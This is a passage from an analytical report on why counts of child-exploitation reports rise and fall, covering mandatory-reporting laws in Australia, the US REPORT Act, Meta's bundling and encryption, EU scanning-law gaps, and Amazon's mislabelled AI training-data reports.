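| Substantiated, as a share of investigations | 35% | 24% | |
| Substantiated, as a share of reports | 24% | 13% | |

The number of confirmed cases doubled, while the share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell by almost half. Both can happen because a duty makes people report weaker suspicions. A teacher who is free to choose may report only when fairly sure, but under a duty the same teacher also reports when less sure. These additional reports are less likely to be confirmed, which lowers the share, but some are confirmed, which raises the total. After the law, the professions in Western Australia filed 1,786 more reports a year, and the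 state confirmed 167 more cases. About 9 percent of the additional reports therefore led to a confirmed case, compared with 24 percent of reports before the law.

Teachers' reports grew the most, according to a review of the study by Mandate Now (2016), a British group that campaigns for mandatory reporting. The review says that teachers made about 220 reports a year before the law and 2,600 a year in 2011–12, while the police made 360 and 1,287. The later figures can't be yearly, because together they far exceed the average for all five professions, and are probably two-year totals. If so, teachers were filing about six times as many reports a year as before the law, and the police less than twice as many.

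The share of reports that were confirmed fell partly because investigators could not keep up in the first two years after the law. The share of reports they investigated fell significantly before returning to its old level. Reports levelled off from 2010, but confirmed cases kept rising, to about 380 a year in 2011 and 2012, according to Mandate Now. That implies an average of about 270 a year in the first two years. The later rise is most likely because investigators had caught up, so the number of confirmed cases also depends partly on staffing.

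An unconfirmed report may still be true, because most sexual abuse leaves no physical evidence and agencies differ in how much proof they ask for. The 13 percent is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the share of reports about real abuse.

### Physical abuse and the state of Victoria as comparisons

Other changes in Western Australia in 2009 could be mistaken for effects of the law. To help separate them, *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (Mathews, Bromfield and Walsh, 2020) compares reports of sexual abuse in Western Australia with reports of physical abuse there, which the new duty did not cover. It also compares Western Australia with Victoria, which had required reports of both kinds of abuse since 1993 and did not change its law in these years. The study counted each child once a year, whoever made the report.

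In Western Australia, about 310 of every 100,000 children were the subject of a sexual abuse report each year before the 2009 law. The rate was about 540 in 2009–10 and 630 in 2011–12. The rate for physical abuse rose from about 350 to 485 in 2009, even though nobody had a new duty to report it, but had fallen to 380–400 by 2011–12. The researchers think the new law and the attention around it temporarily made people more alert to every kind of abuse. The lasting increase was almost entirely in reports of sexual abuse, which the law covered, and this is good evidence that the law caused much of it.

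In Victoria, the rate for sexual abuse stayed at about 335 until 2009, then rose 73 percent to 580 in 2012 without any new duty to report. The researchers attribute this rise to a series of government inquiries and the press coverage of them. One of the inquiries was national, so publicity may also explain some of the later rise in Western Australia. It can't easily explain Western Australia's jump in 2009, when Victoria's rate was still flat.

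The effect of a duty on the long-run level of reporting is less clear. Before 2009, Western Australia's reporting rate for sexual abuse was only slightly below Victoria's, although Victoria had had a duty for 15 years. But Victoria's average rate for physical abuse was 2.8 times as high as Western Australia's, and the researchers knew of no evidence that children in Victoria suffered substantially more of it. Mathews (2020) is more confident, writing in *Strengthening Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in Europe* that a jurisdiction with a duty will find up to five times as many proven cases as a similar one without. Mathews led most of this research and has advised several governments on such laws, so studies by other groups would strengthen the case.

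In an earlier analysis of 20 years of data from Victoria, reports of sexual abuse rose for two years after the duty began in 1993 and then stayed level for 12. A new duty therefore seems to raise reports to a higher level, where they plateau. The American figures can be checked for the same pattern.

### What happened when schools closed

Reports can also fall because the people who make them no longer see children. In the United States, school staff are the largest source of maltreatment reports, and in March 2020 most schools closed. In *Suffering in Silence*, Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020) used earlier county data to estimate that Florida received about 15,000 fewer allegations in March and April of that year than it normally would have, a shortfall of 27 percent. Using data on school districts' staff and spending, they attributed most of the shortfall to the closures.

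The study can't show whether abuse rose or fell in those two months. Someone reading the count as a measure of harm would have concluded that abuse fell by a quarter, which would be surprising when families were under more strain than usual. In the formula, a sharp fall in d lowered R, whatever happened to v.

### What the REPORT Act changed

The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, or REPORT Act, became law on 7 May 2024. It requires providers to report two more federal offences once they become aware of them: sex trafficking of a minor and enticement. Enticement means persuading or coercing a minor into prostitution or illegal sexual activity, or attempting to. Providers could already report both offences but did not have to.

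The Act also raised the maximum fines for a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report. For a first failure, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. For a repeated failure, it rose from $300,000 to $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. The Act extended the period for keeping reported material to a year, which does not directly affect the count.

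Congress also invited NCMEC to publish guidelines within 180 days on how to recognise the two offences. NCMEC's *Guidelines on Identifiers of Online Enticement and Child Sex Trafficking* (2024) came out on 29 October, a few days before the deadline.

Reports of enticement and trafficking both rose steeply. Enticement reports went from about 187,000 in 2023 to 546,333 in 2024 and more than 1.4 million in 2025. Trafficking reports from all sources rose from 26,823 in 2024 to 113,530 in 2025, a 323 percent increase. Trafficking reports from providers alone rose more than twelvefold, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. More than a third of the roughly 305,500 trafficking reports the CyberTipline has received since 1998 arrived in 2025.

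### Is the new trafficking figure more realistic?

Shehan (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026) told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that the law was starting to give "a more realistic reflection" of how many children are trafficked for sex online. On this view, the trafficking was already happening, but few companies reported it because the law didn't require them to. Bowman and Lundstrom, in the magazine *Children's Voice*, also take the sudden jump in reports as a sign that much trafficking had long gone unaddressed.

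Western Australia's experience supports part of this argument. The extra reports made there under a duty to report included real cases, and it would be strange if none of the American ones did. A count that depended on a few willing companies was also bound to miss a lot. But there are good reasons to think that the new count, though more complete, is still a poor guide to the number of children.

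One reason is that the category is broad. US law doesn't require a third party who sells the child, which is how many people picture trafficking. A buyer who offers a child anything of value for a sex act commits the offence, and NCMEC's guidelines list food, shelter and transport among the things that count. In the guidelines, "child" also covers an unspecified child whom a would-be buyer is looking for, so a company can correctly file a trafficking report that involves no particular child. The police have good reason to want such reports, but their total isn't a count of trafficked children.

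The definition of the offence was just as broad before 2024, so its breadth alone explains none of the increase. The breadth matters because companies now have to report everything the definition covers, and because the guidelines tell them which category to select. If someone is enticing a child into prostitution, NCMEC asks companies to select trafficking instead of enticement. If someone is selling CSAM and there is no other sign of trafficking, it asks them to select CSAM. Some of the new trafficking reports may concern conduct that companies used to report under another category, or would have if they had noticed it. NCMEC has not published an estimate of how many.

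Companies may also be reporting defensively. A company that fails to report now risks a fine several times as large as before, while the Act contains no fine for reporting too much. This strengthens the incentive to over-report that Grossman and colleagues described, and a suspicious conversation is often harder to judge than a picture. But nobody has measured the effect on trafficking reports, and the total number of reports fell in 2024 even though the higher fines also apply to CSAM.

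The remaining explanation is that trafficking itself grew. NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* lists "the growth of trafficking online" as one of several causes of the increase, alongside the law and better compliance by companies. It gives no evidence for this cause and doesn't specify how much each one contributed. In testimony, Shehan described the higher volume as a direct result of the law.

### Missing children in Texas

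NCMEC was much more definite about a similar increase in its missing-child cases, saying it is "not a sign that more children are going missing". It assisted with 32,167 such cases in 2025, up from 29,568 in 2024. Texas had the largest increase of any state, and a 2025 law there requires that every missing child reported to the state's police also be reported to NCMEC within two hours.

This explanation is convincing because the Texas law makes police forward reports they already have. It doesn't ask anyone to look for more missing children or decide what counts as one. Police records can therefore show whether the number of missing children rose too. Nobody has an equivalent record of online trafficking from before 2024.

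Even so, in both cases a new law required somebody to send NCMEC reports it had not been receiving, and the count rose. In September 2025 NCMEC published its half-year figures under the headline *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), although in the article NCMEC attributes the jump in trafficking reports to the REPORT Act. The figures show a spike in reports, but they don't show that crimes spiked too.

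### Timing

If a law caused an increase, the increase should begin after the law did. Annual totals are too coarse to test this, because the REPORT Act took effect in the fifth month of 2024, but NCMEC's half-year figures make a rough test possible. Subtracting them from the annual totals gives the second half of each year:

| Period | Enticement reports per month | Trafficking reports per month |
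|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15,600 | 1,400 |
| January–June 2024 | 48,800 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2024 | 42,200 | 3,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 86,500 | 10,500 |
| July–December 2025 | about 147,000 | 8,400 |

The trafficking figures followed a pattern similar to Australia's. Reports were running below their 2023 level in the first half of 2024, more than tripled in the second half, and tripled again in early 2025. Then they fell by about a fifth. NCMEC's *Child Sex Trafficking* places the start of the sharp increase at the end of 2024, when companies also received the guidelines. Trafficking itself may have grown too, but growth in the crime alone would probably not begin so soon after a change in the law and level off within a year.

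Enticement reports followed a different course and most likely rose steeply before the Act passed. In the first half of 2024, NCMEC received 292,951 of them, over 100,000 more than in the whole of 2023, although the law was in force for only the last eight weeks of that period. For the law to have caused the whole increase, reports would have had to stay at their 2023 rate until 7 May, rise to about 4,100 a day until the end of June, and then fall to 1,400 a day for the rest of the year.

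The Senate approved the bill in December 2023, so companies might have begun reporting before the law required it. But the bill also covered trafficking, and trafficking reports did not rise until later. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety* (2025) attributes the 192 percent rise in enticement reports in 2024 "in part" to the new law, but these figures imply that the law's part was small.

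The law may have had more effect in 2025. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* cites an average of 69,636 enticement reports a month from January to April of that year as a sign of the law's impact. Companies may have needed time to change their systems, and some may have taken longer to do so for enticement than for trafficking. However, the monthly average rose by another 70 percent in the second half of 2025, more than a year after the law took effect. That later rise does not fit a one-time increase in reporting, unless one or more large companies complied very late.

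The early rise shows that something other than the law was increasing reports of enticement. The cause could have been more offending, but also better detection or a change at one large company. NCMEC attributes part of the 2025 increase to financial sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share sexual images of a child unless the child pays. Reports of financial sextortion averaged 137 a day that year, 37 percent more than in 2024. That is about 13,500 more reports over the year, less than 2 percent of the increase of over 850,000 in enticement reports. Companies may not label every case, but the published breakdown leaves most of the increase unexplained.

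### Reports that the law did not affect

A comparison group, such as physical abuse in Western Australia, helps when several things change at once. CSAM reports are a poor comparison here because the system for reporting CSAM also changed in 2024. Trafficking reports from the public are a better comparison because the Act gave ordinary people no duty to report. If trafficking had grown many times over, reports from parents, victims and other members of the public should have increased too.

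Between 2023 and 2025, trafficking reports from providers rose more than twelvefold, while those from everyone else fell by an estimated 13 percent. Reports from all sources rose by 55 percent in 2024, according to NCMEC (2025), which implies a total of about 17,300 in 2023. Providers filed 8,480 of these, leaving about 8,800 from everyone else, who filed 7,653 in 2025.

This is strong evidence that the increase came mainly from changes in what companies noticed and reported, because it is very hard to believe that trafficking itself rose twelvefold with no increase in reports from the public. Trafficking may still have grown where outsiders don't see it, such as in private messages between an adult and a child who tells nobody. The public may also have become more or less willing to report for reasons unrelated to the law.

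### Confirmed outcomes

Timing and comparison groups can show that a rise comes from changes in reporting, but finding out how many of the added reports concern real victims requires following them up. In Western Australia, about one extra report in eleven led to a confirmed case. Providers filed some 97,000 more trafficking reports in 2025 than in 2023. About 9,000 of these extra reports would lead to a confirmed case at the Western Australian rate, but fewer than 1,000 would at a rate of one in a hundred.

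No American evidence favors any of these figures over another, and the police rarely tell NCMEC what became of a report. NCMEC could still narrow the range by publishing how many trafficking reports concerned an identifiable child, and how many different children there were, for the years before and after the law. If the number of children rose nearly as much as the number of reports, the claim that the reports now give a more realistic picture would be much stronger.

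## When the count falls: bundled reports, encrypted messages and a gap in European law

Congress widened the duty to report in 2024, but the number of reports NCMEC received fell 43 percent, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of that drop came from a change in how Meta files its reports. The rest is harder to explain, but much of it probably came from Facebook losing the ability to scan private messages.

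### How bundling works

Suppose 10,000 people share the same shocking video in one week, and a company's software recognises every copy. Before 2024, the company would typically have filed 10,000 reports. Now a large platform can bundle the incidents into one or a few reports that still list every user and upload. In the formula, k (reports per incident) drops from 1 to almost zero, although people's behaviour has not changed.

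NCMEC introduced bundling to spare itself and the police thousands of near-identical reports. It is meant mainly for "viral" or "potential meme" content, NCMEC's terms for images and videos that many people share because they find them funny or appalling. Meta began bundling in March 2024. A year later, Meta was still the only company bundling reports, NCMEC's president said in *Testimony of Michelle DeLaune* (DeLaune, 2025). Meta had filed about 85 percent of all reports in 2023, so NCMEC expected the total to fall steeply.

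To find out how much of the fall was due to bundling, NCMEC counted each incident in the bundled reports separately, which gave a total of 29.2 million incidents for 2024. Bundling therefore accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million fall, or 55 percent. Companies would have had to report another 7 million incidents in 2024 to match the 2023 total.

### Can 2023 reports be compared with 2024 incidents?

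NCMEC compares the number of reports in 2023 with the number of incidents in 2024. This is fair if each 2023 report covered one incident, which is probably close to the truth, but there could be errors in both directions. If many reports covered several incidents even before bundling began, there were more than 36.2 million incidents in 2023 and the real drop was larger than 7 million.

Duplicate reports would have the opposite effect. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) describes its new system as a way to reduce "repeat or near-identical submissions". If Meta used to report some uploads twice and then stopped, the count would have fallen without any fall in incidents, and part of the 7 million would also reflect a change in counting. NCMEC's testimony to Congress gives no estimate of either error.

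The two totals also cover different mixes of offences. Reports of enticement and trafficking, which the REPORT Act made mandatory in May 2024, rose by about 370,000 that year. Reports of everything else, mostly CSAM, therefore fell by about 7.4 million.

Counting files instead of reports may not solve the problem. NCMEC received 54.8 million images in 2023 and, according to Thorn's summary, 28 million in 2024, a fall of 49 percent. If a bundled report includes a viral image only once, bundling reduces the file count too.

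The main text of NCMEC's annual report for 2025 gives the number of reports, 21.3 million, but not the number of incidents. Reports rose by 0.8 million from 2024, but enticement reports alone rose by more than 850,000, so reports of everything else fell slightly. Without an incident figure, we cannot tell whether Meta put more incidents into each bundle or companies noticed fewer incidents. Meta's letter also mentions a temporary surge of duplicate reports in mid-2025, after the company expanded its scanning of Instagram, and these duplicates pushed k up while bundling held it down.

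### The missing 7 million

NCMEC has identified three causes of the remaining drop. The smallest is that in November 2024 Meta stopped reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but were not CSAM. NCMEC's chief legal officer estimated in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (Souras, 2025) that this removed at most 100,000 to 200,000 reports. This is an improvement because it lowers F, the number of false reports. If the estimate covers only the last weeks of 2024, the change could mean around a million fewer reports in 2025.

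Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and the cloud storage company Synchronoss also filed fewer reports than in 2023. Each company's count fell by at least 20 percent, and NCMEC could not explain why.

Facebook matters far more than either. Even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for the images that Meta no longer reports, Facebook filed about 6.9 million fewer reports than the 17.8 million it filed in 2023. This 39 percent fall accounts for nearly the whole net drop. Reports from all other companies combined therefore hardly changed, so increases at some must have offset the decreases at Google, X and the others. This fits a statement by Alex Murray of Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted in the NZ Herald, that other top social media firms had increased their detection and reports while Facebook's declined.

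DeLaune called end-to-end encryption the "likeliest factor". The sender's device scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company's servers carry the message but can't compute a hash of a picture inside it, so they can't use hash matching. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, Facebook's chat service, in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024.

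The timing of the drop and its concentration at Facebook are consistent with encryption as the cause. But Facebook also began bundling reports during the same months, so the case for encryption depends heavily on whether NCMEC adjusted correctly for bundling.

Bundling should have had much less effect on referrals, the reports with enough detail for police to act on, because NCMEC normally classes reports of viral imagery as informational. According to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, referrals about CSAM still fell by about 24 percent between the first and second halves of 2024, as one would expect if Messenger became fully encrypted in the middle of the year.

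The pattern is much less consistent across countries. NCMEC compared 199 countries and territories that had at least 50 such referrals in each half of the year. Referrals fell in 91 of them, rose in 88 and stayed about the same in 20. They fell by 54 percent in the Philippines and 24 percent in Venezuela, but rose by 72 percent in Ukraine and more than tripled in Kazakhstan. Encrypting Messenger worldwide should reduce reports wherever many people use the app. Differences in its popularity could explain why referrals changed little in some countries, but not why they more than tripled in Kazakhstan.

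NCMEC gives no definitive explanation for any country. It suggests that the REPORT Act may have led companies to choose categories more accurately, which would move some reports out of the CSAM category. More accurate categories can't explain much of the fall, because CSAM made up about 97 percent of reports, and because referrals for enticement also fell, by 9 percent.

Meta's removals and its reports had already moved in opposite directions in 2023, so its numbers can evidently change for reasons that outsiders can't see. Encryption is still the best available explanation for most of Facebook's drop, but nobody has published the figures that would confirm it, such as separate monthly report counts for Messenger and the rest of Facebook.

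### Meta's reply

When the 2024 figures came out, a Facebook spokesman said that grouping viral content had "contributed significantly" to the drop, and Meta repeated this in its 2026 letter. Grouping does explain 8.7 million of the drop, but not the other 7 million, which remained after NCMEC put the bundled incidents back into the count.

In the letter Meta also argues, as NCMEC does, that its high numbers reflect its investment in detection. By the same reasoning, if Facebook's 17.8 million reports in 2023 showed how much it was detecting, a drop of 6.9 million suggests that it was detecting less.

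Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley releases new and disturbing information on online child exploitation*, compared with 30.7 million in 2023. Reports from everyone else nearly doubled over the same period, from about 5.5 million to more than 10 million, so the decline in the national total since 2023 comes entirely from Meta.

### What encryption hides

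Encryption lowers d, the share of incidents that a company notices, but not to zero. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end and was still among the top reporting platforms in 2023 and 2024. An encrypted service can act on complaints from users, who can show the company what they received, and it can scan whatever is unencrypted, such as profile pictures. But two people who willingly exchange CSAM in a private chat are unlikely to complain or to carelessly put the material where the company can scan it.

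Nobody outside Meta can calculate how far d fell at Facebook, because the number of actual incidents may have changed at the same time. Facebook's adjusted reports in 2024 were 61 percent of the 2023 figure. Several combinations would produce that result, assuming that Facebook still reported the same share of what it noticed:

| Change in actual incidents on Facebook | Change in detection rate |
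|---|---|
| Fell by 39% | None |
| Fell by 10% | Fell by 32% |
| None | Fell by 39% |
| Rose by 25% | Fell by 51% |
| Doubled | Fell by 69% |

The first row is hard to believe, because it would mean that well over a third of the problem disappeared in one year, just as Facebook happened to encrypt its messages. The reports cannot show which of the other rows is correct. Encryption might have attracted offenders to Messenger, which would point to the lower rows, but the reports cannot show whether it did.

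Both NCMEC witnesses told Congress that the decrease does not mean fewer crimes are occurring. This is a fair warning against reading the count as prevalence, but it goes too far as a statement of fact, because the count can't show whether crime fell. Souras added that many platforms are "failing to meet their obligations". That may be true of some companies, but a drop in reports caused by encryption isn't evidence of it, since a company has no duty to report what it can't see. NCMEC's other complaint, that Meta chose to blind itself, describes the situation better.

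Instagram may soon show what happens to reports when encryption is removed. Meta has announced the removal of end-to-end encryption there, and in August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to keep that policy for five years, according to Crowell & Moring's *The next saga in the end-to-end encryption debate* (2026). If encryption was hiding many incidents on Instagram, reports should rise, and the rise would be a sign of better detection rather than a wave of new abuse.

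### Two gaps in European law

Europe has twice removed the legal basis for scanning messages, with very different results. The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies to monitor messages without users' consent. In December 2020 the directive began to cover online messaging services, before an exemption for finding CSAM was ready. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued. In mid-2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning again.

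During the gap, NCMEC recorded 58 percent fewer reports linked to the EU. The child-protection group ECPAT Deutschland (2026) cited this figure when the exemption was about to expire. If nothing else changed, scanning private messages must have produced at least 58 percent of those reports before the gap, and probably more, since some companies kept scanning throughout.

The gap did not visibly reduce the world total, which rose by 7.6 million in 2021. If Europe still accounted for about 6 percent of reports, as in the data of Bursztein and colleagues, a 58 percent drop in European reports for seven months would have lowered the year's total by only about 2 percent.

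The second gap began on 3 April 2026, when the exemption lapsed. The European Parliament had rejected an extension in March by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption had covered services such as messaging, webmail and internet telephony, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026). Germany's federal police, the BKA, warned of a drastic decline in tips. The German detectives' union, BDK, said police were losing a central basis for uncovering abuse.

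No such decline had appeared in Germany by late June. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported for the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but the BKA said that the figure regularly fluctuates and that it could not yet establish a concrete link with the end of the exemption. A fall of 58 percent from the 2024 average of 562 tips a day would have left about 240.

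The reason is that the companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced before the exemption expired that they would continue, and they relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. Detection apparently changed very little after the law changed in 2026. Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. That may be premature, since the figures cover less than three months in one country, and companies may have kept scanning partly because they expected the EU to restore the exemption soon.

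The EU restored the detection powers on 23 July 2026, after a gap of almost 16 weeks. The new rules run until April 2028 and exempt encrypted services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal as examples of these services.

### What an interruption can measure

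The 2021 gap in European law is better evidence of how scanning affects the count than Facebook's encryption is, because it began abruptly and did not coincide with a change in the reporting form. The amount of abuse material that Europeans share is unlikely to have fallen by more than half within a few weeks without another cause, so most of the 58 percent drop must reflect reduced detection.

Even an interruption this clean shows only the relative fall in detection, not how much abuse there was before or after. A region with 100,000 incidents where companies detect half would produce 50,000 reports, and so would a region with 1 million incidents where they detect a twentieth. If an interruption cut detection by 58 percent, both regions would produce 21,000 reports, even though the second had ten times as much abuse.

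An interruption in reporting also can't show how many children went without help, because nobody can trace the investigations that unfiled reports would have started. The nearest substitute is to look at how police assess the reports they do receive.

### Lost leads or useless reports

Child-protection groups and many police forces see the missing reports as lost leads. ECPAT Deutschland says voluntary scanning helps identify thousands of victims a year. Murray said encryption had stopped Facebook from seeing crimes on its platform, which made it harder for the National Crime Agency to gather evidence, protect children and arrest offenders. On this view, any missing report could have been one of the few that uncover ongoing abuse.

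Privacy advocates reply that many of the reports are of little use and hardly justify scanning everyone's messages. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, told AFP that scanning offers an "illusion of security". He instead wants undercover work against actual suspects and the systematic removal of abuse material from the open internet.

German figures give this argument some support. The BKA received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them, or 52 percent, were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint release by the interior ministry, the police and the federal abuse commissioner, BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025). heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA passed on only about 16,000 cases from these tips to authorities in the German states, or about one case for every 13 tips. Several tips may concern the same suspect, so the other tips were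 not necessarily useless.

Companies report under American law, and a report can be correct under that law and still describe nothing criminal in Germany. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, therefore goes too far when she calls the irrelevant tips false reports. But they have much the same practical effect on the German police as false reports would, because officers have to look at nearly 100,000 files or messages a year that they can't act on, including some private pictures of teenagers.

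Reports are hard to use partly because of how companies and NCMEC handle them, which could improve without any change in scanning. In a statement quoted by The Record, NCMEC complained that technology firms boast about the number of reports they file but don't disclose that millions of those reports lack basic information. Meta says that a coding error at NCMEC sent lower-priority reports straight to American task forces, and that fixing it in early 2026 cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45 percent.

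Even when only a small share of reports is useful, losing reports can do harm, depending on which ones disappear. Bundling mainly affects reports of viral content, which are the least useful to police, and it still keeps the details of every user. Encryption hides private messages of every kind, including those between an offender and a child.

In Germany, the number of relevant tips rose by 19 percent, from 89,336 in 2023 to 106,353 in 2024, according to a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag (2025). In the same year, Facebook encrypted Messenger and NCMEC's worldwide count of incidents fell by 19 percent. German police might have received even more usable tips without encryption, but the worldwide fall was a poor guide to how many reached them.

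## Amazon's 1.1 million reports from AI training data

The total number of reports fell after 2023, but reports that NCMEC counts as connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon filed about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. According to the company, none of them concerned AI-generated CSAM, and 99.6 percent did not concern CSAM at all. The 99.6 percent figure came out only in April 2026, after the press had presented Amazon's reports first as evidence of huge numbers of AI-generated abuse images, and later as evidence that AI training data was full of real ones.

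### How the story changed

In July 2025 the New York Times reported "an explosion" of CSAM produced with AI. The article, which also ran as The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), put the number of reports of AI-generated CSAM at 485,000 for the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 for all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of these reports, OpenAI about 75,000, and Stability AI, which makes a popular image generator, fewer than 30. To explain why Amazon might find more AI-generated images than other companies, an NCMEC official said in the article that the companies with the most reports tend to be the ones that look hardest, but none of Amazon's reports were of AI-generated images.

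A day later the newspaper corrected the article to say that the 485,000 reports covered attempts to create material with AI as well as finished material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the correction and notes that it still missed what most of the reports were about.

In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, traced the reports to the data that Amazon gathers to train its AI models, much of it from the public web. Before training a model, Amazon runs hash matching on the data, then removes and reports any matches. An Amazon spokesperson said that about 99.97 percent of the company's reports came from this scanning and that none concerned AI-generated material. The spokesperson also mentioned a "high percentage of false positives",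 meaning matches with harmless files, but did not give the percentage.

Three months later, Amazon (2026) told the Senate in a letter that it had made 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025. Employees had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or one in 251. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. If the same proportion held in the first half of the year, the 380,000 reports behind the original headline included about 1,500 reports of actual CSAM, all of them copies of images already on a list.

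These are Amazon's own figures, and NCMEC could not have checked them against the original reports, which contained neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon has some interest in a low number of confirmed images, because a high number would mean it had collected more child sexual abuse material. But a 99.6 percent error rate is also embarrassing to admit to a Senate committee, and Amazon had already acknowledged a high error rate in January.

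### How much of the half-year count was not AI-generated

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn divided Amazon's 380,000 reports by the half-year's total of 485,000 AI-linked reports and concluded that at least 78 percent of the total involved no AI-generated CSAM. The figure is a minimum because some of the remaining 105,000 reports also involved no AI-generated images, such as those about users who had only typed a request.

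NCMEC later gave Congress a lower total for the same six months, 440,419, in its December 2025 testimony (quoted in Grassley, 2026). Neither figure came with an explanation of the difference. The lower total is less than the sum of Amazon's 380,000 and OpenAI's 75,000, which is 455,000. NCMEC must have left out some of these two companies' reports, or the newspaper's figures counted something else, such as incidents instead of submissions.

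Pfefferkorn's conclusion still holds after the revision. If all the reports NCMEC dropped were Amazon's, Amazon still filed 335,000 of the remaining 440,000, or 76 percent. If none were, its share was 86 percent.

The count for 2024 may have the same problem. Amazon filed 30,759 reports that year through Amazon AI Services, an account it created specifically to report what automated scans find in AI training data. If NCMEC counted them all as AI-linked, they made up 46 percent of the 67,000. Amazon has not published a review of its 2024 reports, so nobody outside the company knows how many were false positives.

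Excluding Amazon AI Services from both periods reduces the increase from more than fourteenfold to almost sixfold. The other AI-linked reports numbered about 36,000 in 2024, or 18,000 per half-year, and 105,000 in the first half of 2025 by the newspaper's total. That is still a steep increase, and Pfefferkorn went too far in writing that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. Amazon's tool looks for copies of known images, so its reports don't indicate how many new ones people are making with AI.

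The false positives from Amazon's matching software also distort NCMEC's total for all reports, which rose by 0.8 million in 2025. Without the 1.09 million reports that Amazon retracted, the total would have fallen slightly, to 20.3 million.

### What the "Generative AI" box means

NCMEC's reporting form has had a "Generative AI" box for each file since October 2023, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The technical documentation defines the box as marking a file whose content "is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence", so a company should tick it only if it thinks AI made or altered the picture.

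Companies have used the box much more broadly. According to Pfefferkorn's letter, a tick may also mean that a company found a known image in training data, that a user uploaded such an image to an AI tool, or that a user typed a request for CSAM and got no image. A match in training data may not involve any user the company can identify. Companies can explain what happened in a free-text field, but they don't have to, and a company that files thousands of automatic reports a day may well leave it blank.

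Pfefferkorn and Shelby Grossman had described this ambiguity in a Stanford study published at the end of May 2025, about six weeks before the New York Times article. Pfefferkorn (2025) reports in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, including eight employees of online platforms and AI companies and three of NCMEC. The NCMEC employees confirmed that companies meant different things when they ticked the same box. The researchers found most of their interviewees through existing contacts, so the study can't show how often each meaning occurs. But it does show that NCMEC knew about the problem by February 2025.

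The study also found the opposite error. Platforms reported the CSAM they discovered, but Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* adds that they did not systematically try to determine whether AI had produced it. In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, Pfefferkorn says that among the reasons is that moderators would have to spend longer looking at very disturbing pictures. They might also mislabel a real picture as AI-generated, which could lead police to put aside a report about a child in danger.

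NCMEC's figures suggest that companies usually leave the box blank. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. Even if all those marks were correct, companies labelled only about 7 percent of the AI-generated files that NCMEC identified.

In the usual account of what went wrong, given by both Pfefferkorn and Techdirt, Amazon ticked the box hundreds of thousands of times, yet all companies together marked only 11,000 images and videos in three years. Since Amazon sent no files, its ticks may be missing from that figure. Or NCMEC may have linked the reports to AI in another way, most obviously by the account name, Amazon AI Services. If NCMEC relied on the name, a clearer box would not have been enough to prevent the misunderstanding, because NCMEC itself put the reports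 in the AI category without knowing what they contained.

### Why a cautious threshold produces so many false positives

The software compares two perceptual hashes and declares a match if the difference between them is below a threshold. A loose threshold allows a larger difference, so it catches copies that someone has cropped or altered more heavily, but it also matches more unrelated pictures.

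Loosening the threshold has a dramatic effect when the target is very rare. Suppose a company scans 2 billion pictures, and 5,000 of them are copies of known CSAM:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copies found | 80% | 90% |
| Copies found | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Error rate for other pictures | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| False positives | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| All matches | 4,200 | 1,004,500 |
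| **Share of matches that are correct** | **95%** | **0.4%** |

The loose threshold treats 99.95 percent of the harmless pictures correctly. That sounds excellent, but there are 400,000 harmless pictures for every copy of known CSAM, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false matches than true ones. In general:

**Share correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the share of pictures that are copies of known CSAM, t is the share of those copies that the tool finds, and f is the share of other pictures that it matches by mistake. When p is as small as 0.0000025, the share of matches that are correct depends almost entirely on f. Raising t from 90 to 100 percent would leave that share at about half a percent.

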